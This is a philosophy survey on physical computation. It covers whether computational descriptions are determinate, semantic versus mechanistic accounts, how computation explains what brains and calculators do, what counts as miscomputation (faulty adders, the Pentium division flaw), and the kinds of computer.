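Anderson and Piccinini claim that physical computation is determinate. They say their equal-information criterion rules out the unprincipled groupings that arguments for indeterminacy depend on.

Applied strictly, the criterion excludes both ways of describing the three-range device with two digits, but allows a description with three values. When low and medium both count as 0, a low output and a medium output are the same computational state. But a low output occurs only when both inputs are low, so it reveals that both input digits were 0. We couldn't learn this from the output digit alone, because an AND gate also outputs 0 when only one input is 1. The physical state therefore carries more information about the computation than the digit does. The OR grouping fails for a similar reason, since a high output reveals that both inputs were 1.

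If one input is low, changing the other from low to medium changes the device's output, but a drop of a hundredth of a volt within a range does not. A defender of the AND description therefore has less reason to ignore the difference between low and medium than to ignore small differences in voltage, which we must ignore for any real circuit to pass. The strict verdict is well motivated, but it has the same drawback as the functional profile, because it implies that the pair of devices does not implement the adder even when people use it to add.

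The criterion does not settle whether Sprevak's gate computes AND or OR, because 5 volts carries exactly as much information as its label, whether the label is 0 or 1. So the claim that no indeterminacy remains is true of this gate only if AND and OR are two names for one computation. Anderson and Piccinini can accept this, since Shagrir lists them among the philosophers who leave the interpretation of a device's states out of the theory of computation.

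### Objections to the semantic account

Many philosophers object that some things compute without representing anything. Michael Rescorla's example, taken from Block, is a vending machine that accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and has three internal states. The machine follows its state-transition table whether or not anyone treats a state as representing the money still owed. Shagrir agrees that it implements an automaton but denies that it computes. His denial is consistent with his account, but it will not persuade anyone who regards the vending machine as a simple computer.

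Another objection comes from computer science, where textbooks define computations on strings of symbols without saying what the symbols mean. Shagrir answers that a theory can leave out content even if content helped identify what the theory describes. Claude Shannon's theory of communication, for instance, measures the information in a message without considering what the message is about. The comparison shows only that the textbooks are compatible with the semantic account.

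A calculator would also work the same way if its digits meant something else or nothing at all. Shagrir accepts this. He holds that content affects how we classify a process, not how the process runs, and that many changes of content don't change even the classification. The three-range device supports him here, because its voltages are the same whether it computes AND or OR.

Piccinini's objection about circularity is more serious. Some philosophers hope to use the brain's computations to explain how brain states come to have content. If those computations depend on content, the explanation is circular. Shagrir replies that a theory of this kind can succeed if it also explains the content in non-mental terms. But he admits that no existing theory of mental content is fully satisfactory, so anyone who adopts his account to explain the mind takes on another unsolved problem.

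The argument from the three-range device also has a gap, because it shows at most that content affects the computation of systems that have content. Rescorla thinks content matters to computation in some systems and not in others, and Shagrir concedes that the argument is compatible with this view. To close the gap, Shagrir relies on a separate argument that representation is the best way to distinguish computers from things like stomachs and hurricanes.

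Williams (2023) argues in *Implementation and Interpretation* that semantic and non-semantic accounts need not compete. Non-semantic accounts explain what it takes for a physical system to implement a computational structure, while semantic accounts explain what the system computes. This division suits the three-range device, because it implements both AND and OR by causal conditions alone, and content can then settle which one it computes. Shagrir already treats implementation as independent of content, so his main disagreement with a non-semantic account is over whether implementation is enough for computing.

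### Whether indeterminacy defeats objectivity

Bishop and Nasuto use Sprevak's gate to support their view that computing depends on an observer. They argue that evolution does not remove this dependence, because natural selection favours mechanisms that help organisms survive, and the same mechanism can fit several incompatible computational descriptions.

The gate example does not support so strong a conclusion. An observer may call the device an AND gate or an OR gate, but no consistent relabelling of its voltages makes it an XOR gate. The same is true of the three-range device. An engineer can discover which descriptions fit a device, and this fact rules out most of the candidates.

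The choice among the remaining descriptions may depend on something outside the device without depending on an observer. Whether a woman is an aunt depends on other people, but it isn't a matter of interpretation. Similarly, the arm that a device controls may settle what the device computes, even if nobody is watching. Ma and Kanai leave open whether relations to the environment help determine a computation. What an artefact computes may also depend on what its designers intended.

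There may sometimes be no fact that settles which computation a device performs. If a gate forms by accident and nobody ever connects it to anything, nothing makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate. Its table of voltages is still objective, and so is the table's fit with AND and OR but not XOR, so the indeterminacy limits objectivity without eliminating it. Piccinini originally required that it be a matter of fact which particular computation a system performs. That requirement is too strong for such a gate unless AND and OR count as the same computation. An account can reasonably leave the gate's computation open, but it should not classify the gate as an AND gate without identifying something that makes it one.

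## Testing whether computing explains what a system does

Suppose we type 5 + 7 into a calculator and it displays 12. A physicist who knew the state of every circuit could work out which parts of the display would light up without mentioning addition. But we normally say that the calculator displays 12 because it adds. Under Piccinini's explanation demand, an account of physical computation must show how such appeals to computation explain behaviour, and so what they contribute beyond the physics.

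A complete physical record of a system may leave a lot unexplained. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran three video games on the MOS 6502, the microprocessor in the Apple II and Commodore 64, and studied the chip with methods neuroscientists use on brains. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, and Jonas and Kording could observe all of it without measurement noise, but the methods did not reveal how it worked. A wiring diagram shows which parts of a system can affect one another, but not what the system computes.

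To apply the test to an account:

1. Choose one piece of behaviour and the computation that supposedly explains it.
2. Ask whether the system behaves this way because of the computation.
3. Identify what the computation tells us: how the system does the task, why that computation suits the task, or what the system will do in new conditions.
4. Remove the computation from the explanation and see what we can no longer explain or predict.
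5. Ask whether the explanation requires the system to compute, or only requires a computational description to be useful.

### Digesting and thinking

Chalmers's stomach example is a good first check. Suppose a stomach implements an automaton whose states are "empty", "filling" and "churning". A set of gears could implement the same automaton without digesting anything. So even if the stomach computes, computing is not why it digests. By contrast, a gear calculator that implements the same addition procedure as an electronic one also gets 12 from 5 and 7. Supporters of the computational theory of mind believe thinking is like adding in this respect, and that a system has a mind because of the computations it implements.

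The result depends on which behaviour we want to explain. The fact that a calculator adds explains why it displays 12, but not how much it weighs. Shagrir makes a similar point about nerve cells in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Their mass and odour are objective properties, but nobody mentions them when explaining how we see edges. Similarly, even if a stomach's computational properties are objective, they may be irrelevant to digestion.

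We can use Chalmers's check to find out whether a computation is relevant to some behaviour, but not what the computation explains. Edge detection is a good case for comparing views on what a computation explains, because cameras connected to computers can also detect edges.

### Explaining by parts

Piccinini treats computational explanation as a kind of mechanistic explanation, which explains what a system can do in terms of its parts, their functions and their organisation. We explain a calculator in terms of its processor, memory, keys and display, then the processor in terms of its registers and circuits, and those in terms of logic gates. We can also explain a gate in terms of its own parts, but that explanation is no longer computational.

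The neuroscientist David Marr's theory of edge detection can be read in this way. Cells in the retina and in a relay station deeper in the brain apply a filter to the image, and cells in the visual cortex respond where the result crosses zero. The filtered image is

∇²G * I

Here I is the brightness of the image at each point, G blurs the image slightly, ∇² adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions, and * means applying the filter across the whole image. To do this along a single row of points, without the blurring, we take the change in brightness on each point's right and subtract the change on its left.

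| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Right change minus left change | | +1 | +3 | −3 | −1 | |

The result changes sign between points 3 and 4, where the brightness jumps most. A mechanistic explanation specifies which cells perform each step and how they pass on the results, so it also helps us predict the effects of damaging some of them.

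Shagrir doubts that all computational explanations work like this. One of his examples is the neural network that solves the queens puzzle. If we know the units and their connections, we can work out what each unit will do next. But this does not explain why the network settles, or why it settles on solutions to the puzzle. To explain that, we need facts about the network as a whole. The connection between any two units has the same strength in both directions, which ensures that the network settles. A quantity called the network's energy is lowest when the right number of units are active and no two of them represent queens that attack each other.

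The philosopher Carl Craver replies that explanations of this kind still rest on parts and their interactions. Shagrir agrees, and is willing to call the analysis mechanistic to that extent. Shagrir's example shows only that even a complete list of parts may not explain what we want to know without a mathematical argument about the whole.

### Why this computation does the job

The list of cells also leaves out why locating where the filtered image crosses zero finds edges. Shagrir explains this with his modelling account, in which a computing system's inputs and outputs mirror a relation among the things they represent.

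Marr made the same point with a cash register. The register adds because adding fits the rules of the shop. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, paying for them in two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The relation between the prices and the bill is therefore addition, and the machine adds the digits that represent the prices.

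Let g be the function from a system's physical inputs to its physical outputs, and let R be a relation in the world. The system mirrors R if we can pair its inputs x and outputs y with things X and Y in the world so that

g(x) = y exactly when X stands in the relation R to Y

Besides representation, Shagrir's account requires this mirroring, and the formal structure that the system implements must have the function that g and R share.

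For edges, the shared mathematics is differentiation. The light a scene reflects usually changes sharply at the boundaries of objects, so a calculation that finds sharp changes in the image will usually find boundaries. If objects faded gradually into their backgrounds, the same cells could perform the same calculation without detecting edges, so we could not learn from the cells alone whether they detect edges.

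Researchers also use mirroring to discover computations. A network in the brainstem receives signals that represent how fast the eyes are moving and produces signals that represent their position. Since the change in the eyes' position is the integral of their velocity, neuroscientists inferred that the network performs integration. Shagrir points out that this inference is valid only if we assume the network mirrors the relation between velocity and position.

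The philosopher Frances Egan gives representation a smaller role. In her view, the mathematical function is the core of a computational explanation, and the claim that its outputs represent edges is a "gloss" that connects the function to the ability we want to explain. Shagrir replies that the gloss identifies what the outputs represent but doesn't explain why this function produces outputs that represent edges when others would not.

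He is right that an explanation of edge detection has to mention the world outside the eye. But a supporter of the mechanistic account could mention the same facts about light and objects without making representation part of what computing is. The example is therefore evidence that mirroring is part of many explanations in neuroscience, but weaker evidence that all computing requires it.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

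Geiger and colleagues accept that one network can implement many algorithms, so more than one description of it can be true. They judge which of these descriptions explain the network's behaviour by what we can learn from each about new cases.

Suppose a child succeeds at the task when one pair of objects consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child does this by comparing the two objects in each pair, the same method should work for shapes and arrows, as long as the child can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. A table of the child's answers so far would fit the same evidence but would not let us predict how the child will do with arrows. If the child fails with arrows, we should conclude that the first test did not show a general grasp of sameness.

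Geiger and colleagues think that good explanations have to carry over in this way because we see only a small sample of what people and machines do, and we want to know how they will behave after further learning and on tasks that nobody has completely defined. As evidence, they report that using simple redescriptions to locate an algorithm's variables inside a language model helped researchers predict how the model would handle variations of a task, such as a price in a different currency.

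A description may even explain a system that does not fit it exactly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) draws a comparison with birds, where aerodynamics explains why they can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it. Similarly, symbolic rules may explain why a neural network behaves as it does even if the network only approximates them. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that matches a simple algorithm on every input but one. Strictly speaking, the network implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the error, but the simple one may be the better explanation.

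Besides allowing predictions, a computational description should tell us something about new cases that we could not have learned as easily from the physical description. Campbell and Yang say that the solar system computes its future positions. We can predict those positions from any starting arrangement, but the predictions come from the laws of motion, and calling the process a computation adds nothing to them.

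### Borrowing tools from computer science

The three answers so far all assume that the system computes. Richmond's *How Computation Explains* argues that computational explanations of the brain can succeed without assuming this. In his view, neuroscientists have borrowed tools from another field, as scientists often do.

Richmond thinks we don't need a theory of what makes something a computer when neuroscientists describe a brain with algorithms or circuit diagrams. Similarly, hospital teams have learned from Formula 1 pit crews how to hand patients over from surgery to intensive care, and we can understand why this helps without a theory of what makes something a racing car. Engineers also model traffic jams with equations for fluids without concluding that traffic is a fluid.

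He explains in some detail why these tools suit the brain. Neuroscientists want to describe the causes inside a brain that lead from what an animal senses to what it does. For this they need a language for describing those causes and concepts for asking useful questions about them. Particle physics might describe a brain accurately, but it would be hard to use it even to ask how people memorise lists of words. Computer science is more helpful in several ways:

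- It has methods for ignoring irrelevant detail, such as reducing the current in a wire to a 0 or a 1.
- An algorithm describes the steps between an input and an output, which are what neuroscientists want to discover.
- Programmers build complicated functions from a few simple ones, and neuroscientists hope to find that brains do the same.
- Computer scientists already know a lot about how fast different procedures are and how well they cope with larger inputs.

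Colour vision shows how little computer science an explanation may need. The retina contains several types of cone, a cell that responds more to some wavelengths than to others. Neuroscientists describe certain other cells in the retina as computing

aL(λ) − bM(λ)

where L and M are the responses of two types of cone to light with the mixture of wavelengths λ, and a and b are weights. Suppose both weights are 1, one light produces responses of 8 and 6, and another produces 6 and 8. The sum is 14 for both lights, so it can't distinguish them, but the differences are 2 and −2. The formula is ordinary arithmetic. What comes from computer science is the idea that the retina follows an algorithm, along with knowledge about efficient ways of encoding data. Richmond concludes that an explanation can be more or less computational.

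Richmond argues that scientists do not accept a model just because some mapping connects it to its subject, so this view need not count a rock as computing just because someone could model it as adding 5 and 7. For example, a quantity in a model of memory might represent the strength of connections between nerve cells. If those strengths turned out to have little to do with memory, neuroscientists would reject that interpretation of the model. They could do this without defining "computer", just as astronomers can reject a bad model of the planets without deciding what kind of thing uses calculus.

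Richmond would not object if someone found computational tools helpful for studying the weather. He expects them to work best on systems that engineers or natural selection have shaped to produce suitable outputs from inputs. He thinks we would explain nothing more by calling every system these tools successfully explain a computer. Doing so would also make being a computer depend on scientists' goals and current knowledge.

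This is a good explanation of how neuroscientists can make progress while philosophers disagree about computing. But it still relies on facts about the brain, because Richmond requires a successful model to describe the causes of behaviour correctly. Chalmers could reply that by implementing a computation he means having causes organised as a computational model describes, and that this organisation does not depend on anyone's goals. Richmond could accept these facts and say that we gain nothing by calling them computing. Bishop and Nasuto similarly argue that a computational model that fits a mechanism describes it aptly but does not show that it is intrinsically computational.

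The two views differ more over the mind. Nobody thinks cars get stuck because traffic is a fluid. If computing is likewise only a borrowed description, it cannot be why people have minds. This difference matters greatly for Chalmers's project, though very little for a neuroscientist studying colour vision.

### Explanations that neuroscientists give

Chirimuuta also starts from scientific practice, but she argues that neuroscientists use computation to answer questions that a description of causes doesn't answer. Her main example, as Shagrir recounts it, is a pattern called normalization. Some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a bar at a particular angle, but their response drops if we lay a bar at another angle across it. The neuroscientist David Heeger proposed in 1992 that neighbouring cells, which respond most to other angles, inhibit these cells, and described the effect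 with an equation.

Researchers have since found that the same equation fits other parts of the nervous system, where the biological mechanisms may differ. A description of one mechanism cannot explain why the equation fits so many parts. Chirimuuta explains the pattern by its efficiency, since cells can often transmit more information if the average activity of the cells around them reduces their own. She concludes that computational explanation is distinct from mechanistic explanation, and that a model can explain something even if its parts don't correspond to parts of a mechanism.

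Shagrir thinks Chirimuuta's question comes after his. He asks why a computation suits a task at all, and she asks why the brain uses that computation when others would also suit the task. Edge detection raises both questions. The brain could find edges by taking derivatives in several particular directions, but Marr noted that the filter in his theory requires less calculation.

Kersten cites Chirimuuta among those who criticise accounts of implementation for paying too little attention to how scientists explain things. If an account covers only when a system implements a computation, its defenders can reply that it was never meant to describe scientific explanation. That reply would not help Anderson and Piccinini, because they kept explanation as one of their four demands. They need to say what a neuroscientist learns from a robust description but not from a weaker one.

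### Whether to require an explanatory role

The philosopher William Ramsey's "job description challenge" requires a theory of mental representation to say what representations do in a system because they represent. Shagrir accepts a similar requirement for computing but leaves open how much computation contributes, since scientists might turn out to use the word as a metaphor or because it helps them win grants. Rosa Cao has suggested that in neuroscience, computation may explain no more than computational modelling does.

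It makes sense to leave the question open for brains, because we don't yet know how much of what they do computation explains. But engineers already know that a calculator displays 12 because it adds, so an account that leaves no room for this explanation should fail, whatever we later learn about neurons. An account should also achieve its stated aim. If it is offered as the foundation of a computational theory of mind, it needs to give computation a substantial role in thinking, but an account meant only to sort devices doesn't need to do this.

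### True descriptions that do no work

An account fails this test if it cannot distinguish computational descriptions that explain something from those that are true but explain nothing. Describing the rock and hotplate as counting to four is a simple example of the second kind. We can already work out the rock's temperature at every moment from the rate of heating, and we learn nothing more about the rock by describing it as counting.

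We can test whether a computational description helps explain what a system does by changing or removing the description. If we say that a stomach implements a different automaton, we don't expect it to digest differently, and if we stop mentioning automata, the chemistry explains digestion just as well. But if we say that a calculator multiplies rather than adds, we expect it to display 35 instead of 12 when given 5 and 7. If we stop mentioning arithmetic, we can no longer say what an electronic calculator and one made of gears have in common when both display 12.

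Chalmers, like Geiger and colleagues, knowingly allows some true descriptions that explain little. This is acceptable because they also say how to find the ones that explain more. The simple mapping account provides no way to find them, since it treats the rock's counting and the calculator's adding as the same kind of fact.

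## Testing whether the account allows for computing wrongly

If a faulty calculator displays 10 for 7 + 5, we normally still say that it was adding but got the sum wrong. We would not say this if the screen stayed blank. An account of computation should allow for both kinds of failure and distinguish between them.

Piccinini calls the wrong sum a miscomputation. In his definition, a system miscomputes when:

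- it is computing a function f on an input i,
- f(i) = o₁, and
- the system outputs o₂, which is different from o₁.

A program that runs forever when it should have returned an answer also miscomputes, because never finishing can count as an outcome here. Miscomputing differs from misrepresenting. A sorting machine can put items in the wrong order even if the items represent nothing, and a painting can misrepresent its subject without computing.

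The definition requires a system to be computing f even though its output is not the one f gives. This is hard to explain, because a system's outputs are normally our best evidence of which function it computes.

### An adder that loses a carry

Suppose a broken connection makes a four-bit adder lose the carry from its lowest bit. Given 7 and 5, it returns 10.

| | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones | Value |
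|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Second number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Correct sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Faulty adder's output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The lowest bit produces a carry only when both numbers are odd, and the lost carry is worth 2. Leaving aside sums too large for four bits, the adder therefore follows this rule:

g(x, y) = x + y − 2 if x and y are both odd, and x + y otherwise

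The device gives the wrong sum for 64 of the 256 possible pairs. An engineer would call it a broken adder, but like Schweizer's faulty adding device, it also fits a different function, g. On the simple mapping account, it computes g without error. Causal and counterfactual conditions don't change this verdict, because the device reliably gives the value of g for every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches the same conclusion about causal and semantic accounts. If a computer programmed to compute one function malfunctions, what happens inside it still fits another function, so on these accounts it counts as computing that one.

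The simple mapping account has a further problem. Since it allows any mapping, we could also map the final voltages of this one run to 12, and then the adder would have given the right answer.

Causal accounts handle occasional faults better than faults present from the start. Chalmers's condition concerns what a system does in all or nearly all situations. If an adder gives a million correct sums and one wrong one, its record may be good enough to show that it implements addition, and we can then call the exception an error. This doesn't help with an adder that was wired wrongly from the start, because it has never added reliably.

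### Where the standard comes from

On the mechanistic account, the adder's teleological function sets the standard for correct computation, even if the adder has never added correctly. Piccinini points out that biologists and engineers use a part's malfunctions to explain how the whole system behaves. For example, the broken connection explains why the sum is wrong only for two odd numbers.

Designers or users can give an artefact its function. Tucker (2018) notes in *How to Explain Miscomputation* that Piccinini lets people give a thing the function of computing f only if that thing, or at least a properly working thing of its kind, can compute f. On this condition, a rock that fails to add is not miscomputing, even if someone hoped it would add.

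Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so the standard for whether it computes correctly has to come from elsewhere. Colombo, in *(Mis)computation in Computational Psychiatry*, notes that the mechanistic account can appeal either to what a part contributes to survival and reproduction or to the part's evolutionary history. Both approaches work well for hearts, although anatomists knew a great deal about the heart's structure before they accepted William Harvey's view that it pumps blood.

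Suppose some nerve cells in a brain behave like the faulty adder. To say that they miscompute, we need more evidence that their function is to compute f than the fact that they usually produce f's outputs. If computing g would have served the animal's ancestors equally well, we may have no reason to conclude that the cells' function is to compute f rather than g.

The environment can also make the standard unclear. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Garson. A child becomes aggressive to cope with an abusive home and is later diagnosed with conduct disorder in a safer home. The child's brain may be working as it should, but in surroundings it did not develop to handle. We would have to decide which surroundings set the standard before we could decide whether the brain miscomputes.

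### Malfunctioning and miscomputing

Piccinini wrote in 2015 that a computing mechanism miscomputes if it malfunctions. Tucker objects that a mechanism can malfunction without miscomputing. If a calculator's battery fails, for example, the calculator does not do what it is supposed to do, but it does not miscompute, because it is not computing at all.

Tucker first made this objection in a conference paper, *Miscomputing Individualistically*, using the example of a battery that dies. Piccinini replied that a broken battery is a malfunction but a dead one is not, and in the published version the battery breaks. Piccinini also explained that he had meant only malfunctions in a mechanism's computing, which answers the battery objection.

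Tucker also asks what a malfunctioning system computes. He imagines three devices of the same kind, each of which should output a low voltage when both inputs are 0. The first does so, the second outputs 9 volts, and the third outputs nothing. The second seems to compute the wrong function, and the third seems not to compute at all. Since all three have the same purpose, their purpose alone cannot determine what each one computes.

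Tucker's principle that there is no computation without an output is too strict, because it excludes a program stuck in an endless loop. The processor is still carrying out instructions, so it seems wrong to treat it like a calculator without power. Piccinini's definition handles this case better.

### Tucker's alternative

Tucker proposes that what a system computes depends only on how the system itself works, while what it should compute depends on something outside it, such as its designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. He calls this view individualism. It implies that the faulty adder computes g and should compute f. The mapping account therefore correctly describes what the adder computes, but leaves out what it should compute.

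Piccinini prefers to let a device's function determine how we read its states, even when the device is broken. Suppose a gate is supposed to treat voltages up to 3 as 0 and voltages above 5 as 1. We read the damaged gate's inputs and outputs in the same way and see whether they match what the gate should have done. Tucker has two objections:

- The gate's output may be stuck at 2 volts. If it receives 0 and 1 and should output 1, then on Piccinini's reading it has computed 0 instead. But the inputs have no effect on the output, so it is not computing.
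- The damage may change which voltages the gate distinguishes. Suppose it now treats everything up to 6 volts alike, and it outputs 3 volts when both inputs are 6 volts. On Piccinini's reading, it has turned two 1s into a 0. Tucker thinks it has turned two 0s into a 0, because it no longer responds differently to 6 volts and 3 volts.

Piccinini can answer the first objection by requiring a broken device to respond systematically to its inputs. The second objection is less decisive. If the gate is supposed to output 0 for two 1s, an engineer would record the output as correct and expect errors on other inputs. The engineer needs Piccinini's reading to tell whether the output is right and Tucker's to understand what the damage has done.

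Because Tucker doesn't require a computing system to have a purpose, he has to accept that the solar system probably computes. For readers who find this unacceptable, he suggests a compromise in which a system computes only if computing is one of its functions, but its own workings determine which function it computes. Piccinini doubts that a system's workings can determine this, because we can group its physical states in indefinitely many ways. Tucker replies that he uses all of Piccinini's other conditions to limit the groupings, and that any remaining problem is one of counting too many computations.

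In *The Challenge of Miscomputation*, Fresco and Shagrir (2026) pose a dilemma for every account that defines computing by a norm, or standard. If the norm is to compute one particular function, a system that deviates from it does not compute. If the norm is just to compute some function, a system that computes the wrong one still meets the norm, so it does not miscompute.

Tucker's compromise suggests a solution because it uses both norms. The faulty adder satisfies the general norm by computing g, which makes it a computing system, and it violates the specific norm by not adding. Anyone who adopts this solution must explain why violating the specific norm doesn't stop the adder from computing. A reasonable explanation is that the adder, unlike a calculator with a broken battery, still responds to its inputs by a regular rule.

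### Errors in specification, design and operation

A broken connection is only one source of wrong answers. Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design, while a machine that types a false statement makes an error of conclusion. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, argue that malfunction, as philosophers of technology usually understand it, is only one type of miscomputation. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, summarise Fresco and Primiero's classification, which follows a system from its specification through its design and code to its physical operation. The examples here use a program for a shop.

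| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Someone misunderstands what the system should do, at any stage from specification to code | The designer thinks that prices should exclude tax |
| Failure | Someone formulates a requirement wrongly or carries it out badly in the design, algorithm or code | The algorithm has no step for returned goods |
| Slip | The code contains an error of syntax or meaning | The programmer types the wrong variable |
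| Operational malfunction | The hardware fails while the program runs | A memory chip overheats and loses a price |

Only the last type is a fault in the machine's physical operation. In later work with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Fresco and Primiero concluded that a copy of a program cannot malfunction, because every apparent malfunction comes from the program's design or the hardware.

Piccinini likewise accepts several standards. His blog post *The Importance of Miscomputation* counts errors by designers, programmers and users as kinds of miscomputation. His 2015 list distinguishes a device that does not do what its designer intended from one that does not match its blueprint, since a factory can follow a faulty blueprint exactly.

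Buda and colleagues argue that the classification works less well when nobody has written down exactly what a system should do, as with a machine-learning system, which gets its behaviour from training data. For example, a system that identifies gender from faces might label a man with feminine features as a woman. The label is wrong, but it may be what the system's training supports. They suggest judging the trained model together with its data and training process, so that a fault in the data or the process counts as a design error. This makes it easier to find the source of an error, but someone still has to decide what the system was supposed to learn.

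### Whether miscomputation exists

Dewhurst argues that nothing ever miscomputes. In his view, errors in design, manufacture, programming and use are the fault of people, not the computer. A physical fault either stops the computer from computing or changes the rule it follows.

One of Dewhurst's examples is an AND gate that becomes too sensitive. Suppose the gate adds its two input voltages, each 0 or 5, and gives a high output if the total exceeds 7.5 volts, so both inputs must be high. If the threshold drops to 2.5 volts, one high input is enough, and the gate computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that the gate has malfunctioned but says it follows its new rule correctly. A computer has no access to its designer's intentions and can only respond as its physical structure determines.

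This argument is more convincing for lasting changes than for a fault that affects a single step and leaves the device as it was. In the second case, the device follows the same rule before and after the fault, but one output doesn't fit that rule. Dewhurst could say that the device's structure, and therefore its rule, changed for an instant. But if every departure from a rule counts as a change of rule, we learn nothing by hearing that a device has followed its rule.

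Colombo thinks that miscomputation is real but that, at least in psychiatry, we need meaning to explain it. He discusses a 2014 study by Schlagenhauf and colleagues, who scanned the brains of people with schizophrenia and of healthy volunteers during a learning task. Participants learned from uncertain rewards which choice was better, and the better choice could change. Models of such learning use a prediction error:

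δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward received, V(t) is the value predicted beforehand and V(t+1) is the value predicted for what comes next. Someone who predicted 0.6, received 1 and expects nothing further has a prediction error of 0.4.

The patients had weaker prediction-error signals than the volunteers in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, and the researchers described these signals as aberrant. Colombo argues that a difference in brain activity does not by itself amount to a miscomputation. Nor does a difference in method, since the model that best fitted the volunteers also fitted several of the patients. In his view, the researchers took their standard from a specification of the learning task, not from evolution or survival. That specification relied on what the signals represent and what counts as learning well.

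This is good evidence that scientists can identify errors without first determining a brain region's evolutionary function. But the region may still have such a function, and the standard for error may ultimately depend on it. Colombo also accepts that the standard depends partly on researchers' interests, although experiments can lead them to revise it. His view therefore lacks some of the observer-independence that the mechanistic account is meant to provide for brains.

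### Three errors compared

The accounts disagree most clearly when we apply them to errors with different causes.

The first case is a bit flipped by radiation. A working adder stores 12 as 1100, but a stray particle flips the second digit from the right, so the adder outputs 1110, or 14. The next time it does the same sum, it outputs 12.

The second is a programmer's error. A programmer who wants the average of two numbers writes a + b/2 instead of (a + b)/2. Given 4 and 8, the computer follows the program correctly and returns 8 instead of 6.

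The third is the division flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in 1994. Some entries were missing from a table built into the chip, so it divided certain pairs of numbers wrongly. The correct quotient for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is about 1.33382045, but the flawed chips gave about 1.33373907.

Some of the verdicts in the table are inferences from the accounts, since their defenders have not discussed all three cases.

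| View | Flipped bit | Programmer's error | Pentium flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | A different computation | A different computation | A different computation |
| Causal | An error, if the account allows rare exceptions | A different computation | A different computation |
| Piccinini | Miscomputation from a hardware fault | Miscomputation without a malfunction | Miscomputation relative to the designers' intentions |
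| Tucker | Not covered | Miscomputation relative to the programmer's intentions | Miscomputation |
| Fresco and Primiero | Operational malfunction | Slip or mistake | Design error |
| Dewhurst | Hardware fault, not a miscomputation | Programmer's error, not a miscomputation | Designers' error, not a miscomputation |
| Colombo's semantic definition | Miscomputation, if the digits represent the sum | Depends on whose task sets the standard | Miscomputation, if the digits represent the quotient |

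Tucker's account does not cover the flipped bit because he assumes, for simplicity, that nothing interferes with a system's normal operation. He could add that the adder still has the structure for adding and that the particle kept it from producing the right answer. He would then need to explain why the adder was still computing when the bit flipped.

The error is a slip if the programmer forgot the brackets, but a mistake if they misunderstood how to calculate an average. We cannot tell which it is by examining the program or the computer. Tucker allows several standards to apply to one device, so the same run may be wrong by the programmer's standard and right by the chip maker's.

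The Pentium is awkward for Piccinini because he limits which functions people can give a thing. No chip built to the flawed design could divide these two numbers correctly, however well it worked. If the relevant kind is chips of that design, dividing the numbers correctly was not the chip's function. Piccinini could say that the relevant kind is processors in general, many of which can do the division, but he would need a reason for choosing the wider kind. Tucker has less difficulty, because the chip computed a different function from the one its designers intended.

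### When an account can only describe a different computation

We can correctly say that the broken adder computes g. An engineer who notices that its output is wrong only for pairs of odd numbers can use that pattern to find the broken connection. An account should not fail merely because it provides this description. We should ask whether the account also lets us say that the adder was supposed to compute f, and what would make that true.

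A causal account can pass this test if its defenders add a theory of purposes or standards. They can say that the adder implements g but that its makers built it to implement f. They need the added theory to explain errors, even if they don't need it to explain computing. Such a theory is easy to supply for a calculator and harder for a brain, so defenders who want to base a theory of mind on a causal account must still supply one for brains. Anderson and Piccinini can divide the task similarly between their robust and mechanistic accounts.

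The simple mapping account does worse, because adding a standard of correctness does not help if we can always find another mapping under which the device meets it. An account that treats every wrong output as a failure to compute should also fail this test, because it cannot distinguish a calculator that displays 10 for 7 + 5 from one with a blank screen.

Dewhurst would require an account to make sense of the various things people call miscomputation, rather than to allow for miscomputation itself. This change is reasonable because a damaged part, a badly written program and a flawed chip design need different repairs. But the new requirement still depends on a standard of correctness. Each flawed Pentium did exactly what its circuits determined, and Intel offered to replace the chips because customers had bought them to divide correctly.

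## Testing whether the account recovers the kinds of computer

A flawed Pentium and a faulty pocket calculator can both get a division wrong, but they are different kinds of machine. The calculator offers a fixed set of operations, while a computer with a Pentium inside can also play chess or check spelling if we give it the right program. The taxonomy demand requires an account of computation to shed light on such differences. Piccinini gives three examples:

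- A logic gate performs a trivial operation on a pair of digits.
- A calculator that nobody can program computes a limited number of functions, for inputs up to a certain length.
- An ordinary digital computer can compute any computable function, meaning any function that a Turing machine can compute, until it runs out of memory or time.

To test an account:

1. List the distinctions that computer scientists draw: digital, analog and quantum; hardwired and programmable; special-purpose and universal; serial and parallel.
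2. For each distinction, choose machines on different sides of it and write down what one can do that another cannot.
3. Find the term in the account that applies to one machine and not to the other. If there is none, record a gap.
4. Check that the distinctions can cut across one another, since an analog computer, for example, may have circuits that its users can rearrange.
5. Check that the account has not taken a feature of one kind of computer and required it of all of them.

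### What a program adds

The parity checker made of gears follows a single table with four entries, one for each combination of two states and two inputs. Each entry gives one of two next states and one of two outputs, so each can be filled in four ways, and there are 4⁴, or 256, possible tables.

Suppose we build another device with eight bits of memory, two for each entry, and a mechanism that looks up the right entry and follows it. By changing the eight bits, we can make this device behave like any of the 256 automata, whereas the gears can behave like only one.

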